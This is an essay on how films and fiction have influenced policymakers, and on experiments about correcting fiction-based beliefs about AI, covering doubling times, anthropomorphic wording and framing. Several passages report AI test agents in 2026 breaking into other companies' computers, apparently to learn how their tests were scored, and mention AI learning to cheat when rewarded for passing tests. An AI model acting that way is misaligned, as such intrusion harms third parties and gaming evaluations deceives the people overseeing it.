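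New America also credits the film with an anti-hacking law that later became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and says lawmakers watched clips of it during hearings. Somebody evidently found the film useful for explaining hacking, but Congress might have addressed hacking without it. Real hackers already existed, and the writers based their hero largely on one of them, David Scott Lewis, who as a teenager had used a computer to dial numbers at random in search of other computers to break into.

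*WarGames* is also about a machine that cannot tell a game from a war, but there is much less evidence that this part of the plot influenced policy. The directive dealt with people breaking into computers. Lewis believes that the film led both superpowers to put more humans in charge of their weapons, but he cites no document or official to support this.

New America calls Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, nicknamed "Star Wars", perhaps the biggest example of science fiction influencing policy. The novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council that sent Reagan proposals on space, and he reportedly used some of its wording in the 1983 speech announcing the plan. But they influenced him as advisers, not through their novels. Some people have guessed that Reagan got the idea from a death ray in one of his own films, or from the domes on Mars in the *John Carter* books he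 read as a boy.

### Reagan's diary on *The Day After*

Reagan watched *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he wrote that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy.

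By 18 November Reagan's tone had hardened. In his diary that day, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and said the administration would "take it over" as an argument for carrying on as before. He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, had discussed bringing in a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan did not connect these ideas to the film, though a reader could take them as its delayed effect.

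Reagan had another reason to be thinking about nuclear war that day, because Vessey and the defence secretary had just briefed him on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He had asked for the plan in October 1981, two years before he saw the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes earlier briefings, in 1982, on American targets in the Soviet Union and on what a Soviet attack could do to the United States. Crediting *The Day After* with Reagan's later interest in arms control requires explaining why the film mattered more than these briefings.

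David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine only that the film "supposedly" got Reagan thinking about nuclear controls. Weinberg rejects the idea altogether, maintaining that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before any of the Camp David screenings. Weinberg worked for Reagan and may not want to portray him as someone whose mind a film could change. Reagan's diary mostly supports Weinberg on policy but contradicts him about entertainment, because it records that a film left Reagan greatly depressed.

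### Clinton, Hancock and stories about viruses

The claim that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) changed Bill Clinton's policy on biological weapons has much weaker support. In the novel, a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. *Anatomy of a Crisis* says that Clinton issued several executive orders on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction between 1994 and 2000, "perhaps based on his reading" of the novel and of Laurie Garrett's non-fiction book *The Coming Plague*.

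*The Cobra Event* was published in 1997, so it cannot explain Clinton's 1996 directive on tracking infectious diseases, or the act Congress passed that year to help states respond to chemical and biological attacks. Events in 1995 explain both better. That year a cult released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and details emerged of Iraq's biological weapons programme. The novel could have influenced later decisions, such as Clinton's order for a national stockpile of medicines. But the attacks had already given him good reasons to want one, and he could have found others in Garrett's book.

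Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, described in a February 2021 radio interview what he had learned from the film *Contagion* (Grafton-Green, 2021, *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him*). In the film, the moment of highest stress comes after scientists have made a vaccine, when people fight over who should get it first. Hancock said he had therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult. He said he had also asked early for clinical advice on the order of priority and published it around August or September 2020 to avoid a "big row".

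Hancock added that he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice on this". This is believable, because Britain already had a standing committee of experts to advise on who should receive vaccines, and other governments were also ordering doses in advance. According to the BBC's *Covid*, the country had secured 407 million doses, or about six for every resident. That is far more than the lesson he took from the film required, and makes more sense as insurance against some of the vaccines failing.

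The film may have affected how early Hancock asked for the priority list. The only evidence is his own recollection, which he gave during a public dispute between the European Union and AstraZeneca over shortages that made his vaccine orders look especially good. A note from the summer of 2020 would be stronger evidence. Without the film, Britain would almost certainly still have ordered enough vaccine and drawn up a list, though perhaps a few weeks later.

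### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and directed agencies to work on standards, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and workers' rights. According to Boak and O'Brien (2023), in the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order*, Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

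Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned, and the rest of the report strongly supports this. His science advisers and his cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. He had met technology executives and civil society groups, including in San Francisco in June, before the film opened. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments that the companies had already made.

Boak and O'Brien give better evidence for the influence of AI fakes than for that of the film. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could copy a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of such fakes led Biden to make labelling a priority. This links the fakes to a particular part of the order, and nobody has shown such a link for the film.

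The political scientist Daniel Drezner writes in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* that other outlets then published stories based almost entirely on the anecdote, with no information about the order beyond what the Associated Press had reported. *Entertainment Weekly* said Biden had signed the order "after watching" the film, and *People* wrote that he had "felt more pressure to create AI safeguards". Readers who saw only the headlines on social media could easily conclude that Tom Cruise had inspired American AI policy.

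Drezner thinks all of the headlines he lists suggest this, which is a little harsh. *Deadline* wrote only that Biden's concern about AI had grown after he watched the film, which is close to what Reed said. But that headline can still mislead, because it omits the months of meetings. Drezner also suspects that the film affected Reed more than Biden. Without the film, the order would almost certainly still have been issued, with much the same contents.

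Drezner has written a book on zombies and international relations, and he teaches students how popular culture can inform policymaking. He accepts this kind of research but objects when outlets copy one another until a small, true detail becomes a large, false claim. Readers should be cautious about *WarGames* for the same reason, because a good anecdote about it has been circulating for far longer.

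### When experts advise the film-makers

*WarGames* and *Contagion* are unusual as influences on policy because both films had expert advisers. Officials who learned from them were therefore partly learning from experts.

Lasker met the computer scientist Willis Ware at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and asked him whether a teenager could reach the military's computers. Ware told him that officers often left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in MEL Magazine that the Defense Department had ignored Ware's warnings about intruders for years. If so, the president learned through the film of a danger that the department had ignored. Ian Lipkin, the epidemiologist who advised on *Contagion*, told the BBC that its makers hoped it might help prevent a pandemic.

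Kirby calls this "the WarGames Effect". He found that many scientists work on films to frighten people into supporting a cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects hitting the Earth, wanted to reduce what he calls the "giggle factor", the tendency to find the danger too silly to discuss. Kirby believes that they succeeded and that the films led to public hearings. He doesn't say how he separated the films' effect from that of astronomers' own warnings.

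Expert advice makes a film better evidence, as the earlier example of a studio that took it shows, but an official can easily count that evidence twice. Ware, who advised on *WarGames*, had been among the first to see that other countries could turn the NSA's methods against the United States, and he and Latham were longtime friends. When Latham confirmed to Reagan that the danger in the film was real, his answer and the film drew partly on the same knowledge. Latham's answer was still much stronger evidence than the film because he also knew the NSA's operations at first hand.

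Reagan's question is a good model of how an official can use a film. The plot prompted him to ask, and he acted only after someone who knew the subject had answered. He could not have known from the film alone that the phone line was realistic and much of the rest was not.

### Campaigners who avoided science fiction

Carpenter, who tested the label "killer robots" on the public, also studied the campaigners whom critics accuse of exploiting films. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on her in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of campaign events. She had described much of the history in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

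Scientists began raising the alarm about these weapons around 2007, but the campaign against them did not start until 2013. Humanitarian groups turned down the scientists' first requests for help because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse the groups of spreading Hollywood fears. If Carpenter is right, films about killer robots helped to delay the campaign.

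The campaigners eventually adopted the term "killer robots" themselves. One veteran, Marc Garlasco, told Carpenter that science fiction was too obvious a comparison to ignore, so it was better to mention it once and move on to the real world. Otherwise the campaign tried to distance itself from films. It chose a friendly robot as its mascot and said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. Campaigners used terms such as "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers.

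At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *Terminator* or *RoboCop* when arguing on the floor. Science fiction was brought up by defenders of the weapons, who wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* before promising an "objective" view. Carpenter adds in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the references to science fiction in the wider debate came from the media and independent bloggers.

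Campaigners have an obvious reason to tell interviewers that they rely on law and ethics rather than fear. Carpenter's observations in Geneva are harder to dismiss, although they cover only one meeting. A campaign can also benefit from a frightening newspaper picture that it did not place. Reynolds (2023) mentions research suggesting that science fiction did supply narratives to groups seeking a ban.

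### What lawmakers talk about

If fear of fictional machines were driving American AI policy, it should appear in congressional hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the statements into themes and looked for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

Leach found three claims about AI in the Senate hearings: it would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies had to lead because they would build American values into it. She traces all three to the technology industry, which supplied most of the witnesses. Senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not do such things. At the next hearing, Senator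 Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's quotations don't always support her account of who influenced whom. She says senators took up the idea that the genie is out of the bottle from industry, and quotes an executive from the chip maker NVIDIA and then Senator Cory Booker. But Booker used the metaphor at the first hearing and the executive at the third, and both may have been repeating a common phrase. Leach also chose representative passages rather than counting how often each idea came up, and she is openly critical of the industry.

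She did not study films, so her results cannot show that fiction had no influence. She did find a great deal of optimism in the hearings, which fear of Skynet would not produce. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but still rejected a pause in development, the strongest restriction on offer, on the grounds that it would not happen.

By 2026 lawmakers could cite real systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable that April where Representative Eli Crane asked, in words that sound like a film, whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". The lawmakers also discussed Anthropic's Mythos model and its apparent ability to get past traditional cybersecurity. Others worried about sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic fakes and the energy AI uses. The only reference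 to science fiction in that account was a compliment from Representative Eric Burlison, who said a company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

On 10 August 2026 Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House members, wrote to the speaker to ask for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Their main evidence was hacks of other organisations by test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the July attack that METR investigated. They also cited layoffs and the companies' predictions of mass unemployment, but they did not mention any films.

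The signatories warned that something similar could lead to a "much larger catastrophe", which went beyond what the incidents alone could show. Films may have helped some of them imagine such a catastrophe, but there is no way to tell from the letter. The case for hearings does not depend on this, because someone who had never seen a film about AI would have the same reasons to question a company whose software had broken into another company.

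### The argument that AI regulation rests on fiction

Opponents of restrictions on AI have argued for years that such proposals come from films. ITIF (2016), a technology think tank in Washington, warned that talk of "Skynet"-like machines and other supposed myths could lead policymakers to slow AI down. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) made the causal claim more directly, writing that dystopian novels, films and series were strongly shaping public and political ideas about AI. The full argument goes roughly like this:

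1. Science fiction mostly shows intelligent machines that disobey, rebel or kill.
2. These stories make people, including policymakers, more negative about AI than the evidence justifies.
3. Policymakers propose pauses, bans and licences because of this negativity.
4. Such restrictions are costly, and a government that adopts one may find it hard to lift.
5. Policymakers should therefore correct for the influence of fiction before they restrict AI.

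The first premise is broadly right about famous films, but less so about fiction as a whole. The second is uncertain, because the surveys of robot-film viewers have had conflicting results and the few experiments found small effects or none on the general public.

The third premise is the weakest. Biden's order followed months of meetings, and the campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately avoided films. ITIF did not really establish this premise in 2016 either. It blamed critics driven by fear, opportunism or ignorance, along with a press seeking clicks, and used "Skynet" mainly as a name for what the critics feared. Its list of myths also included job losses, biased algorithms and the end of privacy, all of which can be explained without films.

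The fourth premise may well be true. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, so a temporary ban could outlast its purpose, and licences can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But a government would have to weigh these drawbacks against the risks of AI even if nobody had ever made a film about it.

Even if the third premise were also true, and a senator's fear of AI came entirely from *The Terminator*, the fear could still be correct, because the source of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Reagan's worry about hackers came from the film *WarGames*, and within a week Latham confirmed that the worry was justified.

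The origin does affect how much confidence the belief deserves. Suppose the senator once thought AI had a 5% chance of causing a serious disaster, and films raised this estimate to 20%. If the films contained no real information, the senator should go back to 5%, not to zero. Any further change should depend on other evidence, such as the incidents of 2026. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that policymakers should correct for fiction, but doing so doesn't settle whether they should regulate.

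Optimism about AI can also rest on fiction, as when a lawmaker wants to attract AI companies because their factories resemble *Star Trek*. Technology Liberation Front contrasts today's gloomy stories with *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family with a flying car and a helpful robot maid, but the cartoon is no better as evidence than *The Terminator*.

In another article, *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner explains this borrowing more sympathetically. History has few examples of disasters that could end the world, especially ones involving new technologies, so experts and ordinary people alike turn to stories. If he is right, officials can be expected to rely less on fiction as real cases accumulate, and the letter of August 2026 fits that prediction.

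Real cases also weaken ITIF's claim that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors". In one, an AI system broke into a company to find out how its work would be marked. ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, still told lawmakers at the April roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also asked the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

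## How communicators can correct false beliefs drawn from fiction

A correction should move beliefs closer to the evidence, which can leave a person more worried, less worried, or just as worried about something else. For example, someone who knows Ebola only from *Outbreak* and then learns how the virus spreads should worry less about sitting in a cinema and more about nursing a sick relative. A communicator who aims only to calm people, or only to alarm them, will sometimes make their beliefs less accurate.

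Communicators often don't know the right answer about AI either. They can fairly correct the belief that an AI system must hate someone to do harm, because there is good evidence against it. But experts disagree about how fast a takeoff would be. Someone certain that it would take one night, or that it would take a century, is surer than the evidence allows, and the best available correction would make them less sure.

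Most research on correction has focused on short stories, history films and the coronavirus. Applying it to AI means assuming that the same methods will work on a subject where the facts are less settled.

### Warnings that name the error

A general warning didn't help readers in *Learning errors from fiction*, so Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested whether people were too busy following the story to check it. They warned another group and gave some of them stories simple enough for 12-year-olds, which should have left more attention for spotting errors, but these readers were misled just as easily. Having readers press a key at every error they noticed helped but didn't remove the problem. Even when readers had acknowledged an error, they repeated it on the later test about 5% of the time, according to Dreyer (2013).

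Andrew Butler and colleagues tested a more specific warning in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009). Students read accurate texts on historical topics and watched film clips that agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. Before each clip, they received no warning, a general warning or a specific one. According to Education Week (2009), a teacher giving a specific warning explains what the film shows and what really happened. For the submarine film *U-571*, the teacher would explain that the film shows Americans setting out to capture a German Enigma coding machine, but the British navy actually captured the material needed to break the code.

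The students took a test on the texts a week later. Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn* reports that watching a clip raised correct recall by about 50% when the film and text agreed. When they disagreed, students gave the film's version up to half the time, and a general warning did not prevent this. The specific warning substantially reduced these errors. Butler said in the university's announcement that it had "completely negated" them, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes.

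Education Week reports a sample of 54 undergraduates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students had also just read the right answers and were tested on their recall of that text. People whose ideas about AI come from *The Terminator* usually haven't read such a text, and most people saw the film long before anyone could warn them about it.

A correction can also work after the film. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, told some students to look for errors while they watched. The instruction didn't reduce the misinformation they picked up, and some students later repeated errors they had spotted. Students who received feedback about the errors made far fewer mistakes.

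Readers can sometimes correct false claims themselves. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) adapted the kidnapping story that Appel and Richter had used in German. In the first experiment, students made twice as many wrong judgements about a topic after reading a false claim as after reading a true one. In later experiments, students who corrected the errors as they read made substantially fewer mistakes. Readers can do this only if they already know the truth. Rapp and colleagues had chosen claims that about 92% of students could judge correctly beforehand, and very few people could do the same for claims about AI takeoff.

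Rapp and colleagues also list methods that failed in earlier research, including slowing the story down and pointing out possible errors. Some of these methods made readers rely on the errors more. Pointing out a mistake may just make it more memorable if the reader doesn't also think of the right answer.

Some evidence supports broader methods. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (Houghton, Poirier and Klin, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who first reflected on their own susceptibility to inaccurate information were less influenced by errors in stories. Unlike an ordinary warning, this reflection concerns the reader's weakness rather than the story's. In their own experiments, Houghton and colleagues found that readers repeated more errors from a credible narrator than from an unreliable one. The scientist who explains the danger is usually a film's most credible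 character, so a communicator correcting a film might do best to start with the scientist's lines.

### Replacing a false cause with a true one

Someone who wrongly believes that Americans captured the Enigma machine can correct the mistake by replacing one nationality with another. A false belief about a cause is harder to correct because the cause explains other things the person believes. Suppose someone thinks AI is dangerous because machines will come to hate people. If a scientist tells them only that machines don't hate, they no longer have an explanation for why a machine would do harm. They may decide that AI is safe, or return to the old explanation the next time they read about an AI accident.

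Psychologists call the effect that false information still has after it is corrected the continued influence of misinformation. Houghton and colleagues cite a 1994 finding of this effect by Johnson and Seifert. A common explanation is that people keep believing in a false cause until they have another one that fits the events. If so, a correction should give the true cause as well as deny the false one.

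The film experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Butler's specific warnings gave students the true version as well as the false one, so the results can't show how much the true version added. To test the explanation for AI, researchers could tell one group that machines don't need to hate people to harm them, and tell a second group the same thing plus that a system may learn to cheat if its training rewards it for passing tests. A few weeks later, they could ask both groups, and a third that heard neither message, why an AI system might do harm.

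### Teaching people about doubling

Instruction did little to reduce exponential growth bias in most early experiments. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success with Americans recruited online in March 2020. They told some participants that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants then estimated the past week's cases more accurately, though their estimates still rose too slowly. They also supported social distancing more than participants who were not given the explanation.

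In another study, participants learned the current number of infections and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. Half gave only that prediction, while the others first estimated the total after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. If there were 1,000 cases at the start, the correct estimates would be 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, then 32,000 on day 15. Each step needs only one doubling, which most people can do in their heads. Participants who used the steps gave final estimates that were on average 2.7 times as high as the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

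*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German research note, also reports that teaching people about the bias reduced it and increased support for social distancing. But Lammers and colleagues suspect their own instructions worked because the virus already frightened people and was all over the news. People who feel less threatened by AI may pay less attention to a lesson about its growth.

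Communicators who teach people about doubling should add that doubling times change. If the roughly 200,000 American COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020 had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by 15 April, far more than the country recorded.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested different ways of describing exponential growth. They asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and that measures such as distancing would cut this to 9%. Others read the same facts as doubling times, which the measures would lengthen from three days to eight. The students then estimated the benefit of the measures, either as cases avoided within 30 days or as time gained before the country reached a million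 cases.

| Growth described by | Benefit measured in | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases avoided | About 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided | About 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Days gained | About 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained | About 50 | 50 | 36% |

Giving people a doubling time raised their median estimate of cases avoided almost tenfold, but it was still less than a tenth of the correct number. Asking for an answer in days instead of cases helped much more, perhaps partly because the same misunderstanding distorts an answer in days less. Someone who acts as if cases double every four days instead of three will predict about 176,000 cases after 30 days, when the right answer is nearly a million. Asked when the total will reach a million, the same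 person will say 40 days instead of 30.

Like the readers whom Marsh and Fazio warned, the students made mistakes even though they knew that mistakes were likely. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the same data, reports that among students given growth rates, 83% thought that most other participants would underestimate the number of cases, but 90% underestimated it themselves.

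People who learn about doubling may also come to think that exponential growth is always fast. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to epidemic growth, uses an Olympic swimming pool to show that it can be slow. If someone puts in one drop of water and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds, the pool overflows in six minutes, but it is only about 1.5% full after five. If the drops doubled once a month instead, the pool would take three years to fill and would still look almost empty six months before the end.

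### Whether anyone has tested this for AI

There seems to be no published experiment on whether telling people doubling times corrects their beliefs about AI's growth. In the closest test, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. They randomly assigned participants to read either no forecast or one that predicted job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to an abstract published by UC Merced (2025).

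Forecasts about automation did not change most participants' minds about when it would affect them or what the government should do, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. All three forecasts made people more aware of the risks of automation, but only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggested that people might have found the distant date more believable. If so, viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* may likewise have doubted its sudden ice age.

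One significant result out of three is weak support for that conclusion, because the earlier dates may have had nearly as much effect. The survey also took place in early 2024, when far fewer people had watched an AI system do hours of skilled work. Still, telling people that something will happen very soon may not make them expect it sooner.

The Swiss results suggest a better way to present AI's growth. A communicator could give the doubling time of METR's time horizon and then discuss how long the horizon would take to reach a threshold people understand, such as a working week. Someone would still have to test whether this helps.

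### Words and pictures

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases that give machines human qualities, such as "the model thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such phrases in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They randomly assigned Americans to read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without this kind of language. One version described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

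Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society. The wording made almost no difference to their answers. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. Carpenter similarly found that the label "killer robots" hardly changed opinions about autonomous weapons. Hou and colleagues add that years of exposure to such language could still have an effect that a single reading session cannot detect.

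They also gave 97 people unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, although that is one of the first things such articles might be expected to change.

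Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change in those answers. The result on society is more secure because they asked the same question both times and found very strong evidence of a change.

Together, the results suggest that removing "thinks" from an article won't correct many beliefs. The article's information about AI probably matters more than its verbs, but the two parts of the experiment used different articles and different comparisons, so they don't measure exactly how much more.

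Researchers have tested pictures less. Editors who want to avoid the Terminator pictures that bothered the Future of Life Institute can use Better Images of AI, which offers free alternatives to stock pictures of humanoid robots and glowing brains. Replacing a Terminator picture seems worthwhile, since it is easy and avoids reminding readers of the film. But the effect of the Skynet pictures described earlier depended on the text beside them, so writers will still need to explain the real danger in the article.

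### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In a paper published in April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

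The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained concerned about present harms and in every case worried about them more. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

However, the experiments address only part of the critics' complaint. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so catastrophe could crowd out other subjects there even if the public remained concerned about them. The experiments also used headlines, and a film or a long campaign might have a different effect.

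### Using stories on purpose

Communicators can also use fiction themselves. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guide to surviving a zombie apocalypse, with advice on supplies and planning that would also help in a hurricane. Zombies are a fairly safe choice because few readers will believe they are real.

But a joke that attracts readers may not persuade them to store any water, and the number of visitors to the web page doesn't measure whether it did. To find out, researchers need to compare people who read the zombie version with people who read the same advice without zombies, and preferably check what supplies they have at home a few weeks later.

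*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story, with dated events and two alternative endings. Unlike most film-makers, its writers were trying to predict what would happen, so readers can reasonably treat it as some evidence of what informed people expected. It also vividly depicts a process that films usually skip, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

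A vivid story makes a forecast look more precise than it is, because the writer has to choose one date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a breakthrough will happen in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 55% that it will come later or never. 2027 is the sensible choice because it is the most likely single year, but there is still an 80% chance that it is wrong. Readers who remember only the date will be far too confident, and they may dismiss the whole danger if the year passes without a breakthrough.

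Writers could reduce this problem by printing the full range of dates beside the story, or by telling the same story at two speeds. Alternative endings help readers see that the outcome is open, but they don't help with timing if both endings depend on the same early events. An experiment could also test whether readers remember such qualifications as well as they remember the plot.

A direct argument can also change beliefs, at least briefly. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then the physics lecturer Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, the audience was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares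 (2026) report the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average answer rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. Among 15 people who had already heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

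The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the study had no comparison group. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel they ought to agree with him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, but Kestin moderated the talk and Soares gave it, so independent researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

Even if the talk caused the change, it is hard to say whether it corrected anyone. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question, which did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The Harvard audience's estimates were already higher than that and rose further, which made them less accurate if the survey is the standard, but more accurate if Soares is right about the danger.

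The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares think the link between changed estimates and greater confidence suggests that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with one persuasive speaker could also leave newcomers overconfident about a question on which experts disagree.

All these examples concern bad outcomes. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that backcasting might help close the imagination gap. In backcasting, a group chooses a future it wants and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. A group that wanted AI to shorten hospital waiting lists by 2040 might ask who would need to be checking its diagnoses by 2035, and what law would need to be in place before then. This makes people supply causes and dates, which most of the Budapest students' hopeful futures lacked.

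Vicsek and Pinter proposed the method but did not test it, and they add that its effect depends on the results reaching people beyond expert workshops. Competitions may help reach those people. Scientific American describes a contest, co-organised by the Future of Life Institute, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, though its plot begins with a murder.

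Communicators who balance *The Terminator* with a detailed picture of a good future should present that future as a possibility to work towards, because an audience that takes it as a forecast will only have replaced one belief drawn from fiction with another.

### A worked correction

Suppose someone says, "AI will wake up and turn on us overnight." That sentence combines a claim about mechanism with a claim about speed, and states both as certainties. A reply could treat them separately:

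> A real AI system could do serious harm by pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, or to become conscious and decide to destroy us, as AI does in films. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, apparently to learn how their test was scored. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling repeatedly. The best published result in May 2026 was a system that could complete tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, four times out of five. At the doubling times measured so far, that would reach a 40-hour working week between about April 2027 and May 2028, though progress could slow down or speed up, and results on real research work have been much weaker. This trend doesn't tell us how quickly a far more capable system could cause a catastrophe. Some researchers think it could happen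 too fast for anyone to respond, while others expect years of visible disruption first. Nobody has seen it happen, so claims of certainty deserve distrust.

The dates come from METR's figures. Going from 3.1 hours to 40 requires about 3.7 doublings, which take 11 months at one doubling every 89 days or 24 months at one every 196 days. The table shows how much each part of the reply has been tested.

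| Part of the reply | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm doesn't require consciousness or hatred | Naming the particular error | Tested with history films, on students' recall |
| A system pursues a goal in an unintended way | Supplying a true cause | Plausible, but the film experiments did not test it separately |
| Abilities grow by doubling and may reach a threshold by certain dates | Giving doubling times and asking about time | Tested with epidemics in spring 2020, not with AI |
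| The dates form a range, and experts disagree about takeoff | Stating the uncertainty | Not tested in any of the experiments above |

The reply uses the attack on Hugging Face because it is real and easy to picture. But an example that comes to mind easily could also lead people to expect every AI accident to be a break-in. A communicator with more time could add a less dramatic example, such as a chatbot that gives someone with a nut allergy a recipe containing nuts.

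The passage on uncertainty could also mislead people. Some may hear that experts disagree and decide that nobody knows anything, or that they can ignore the subject until the experts settle it. Others may stop expecting a robot uprising but become equally certain that AI is harmless, which is also unsupported. To detect these effects, researchers would have to ask people what they believe and how sure they are, both straight after the correction and a few weeks later.
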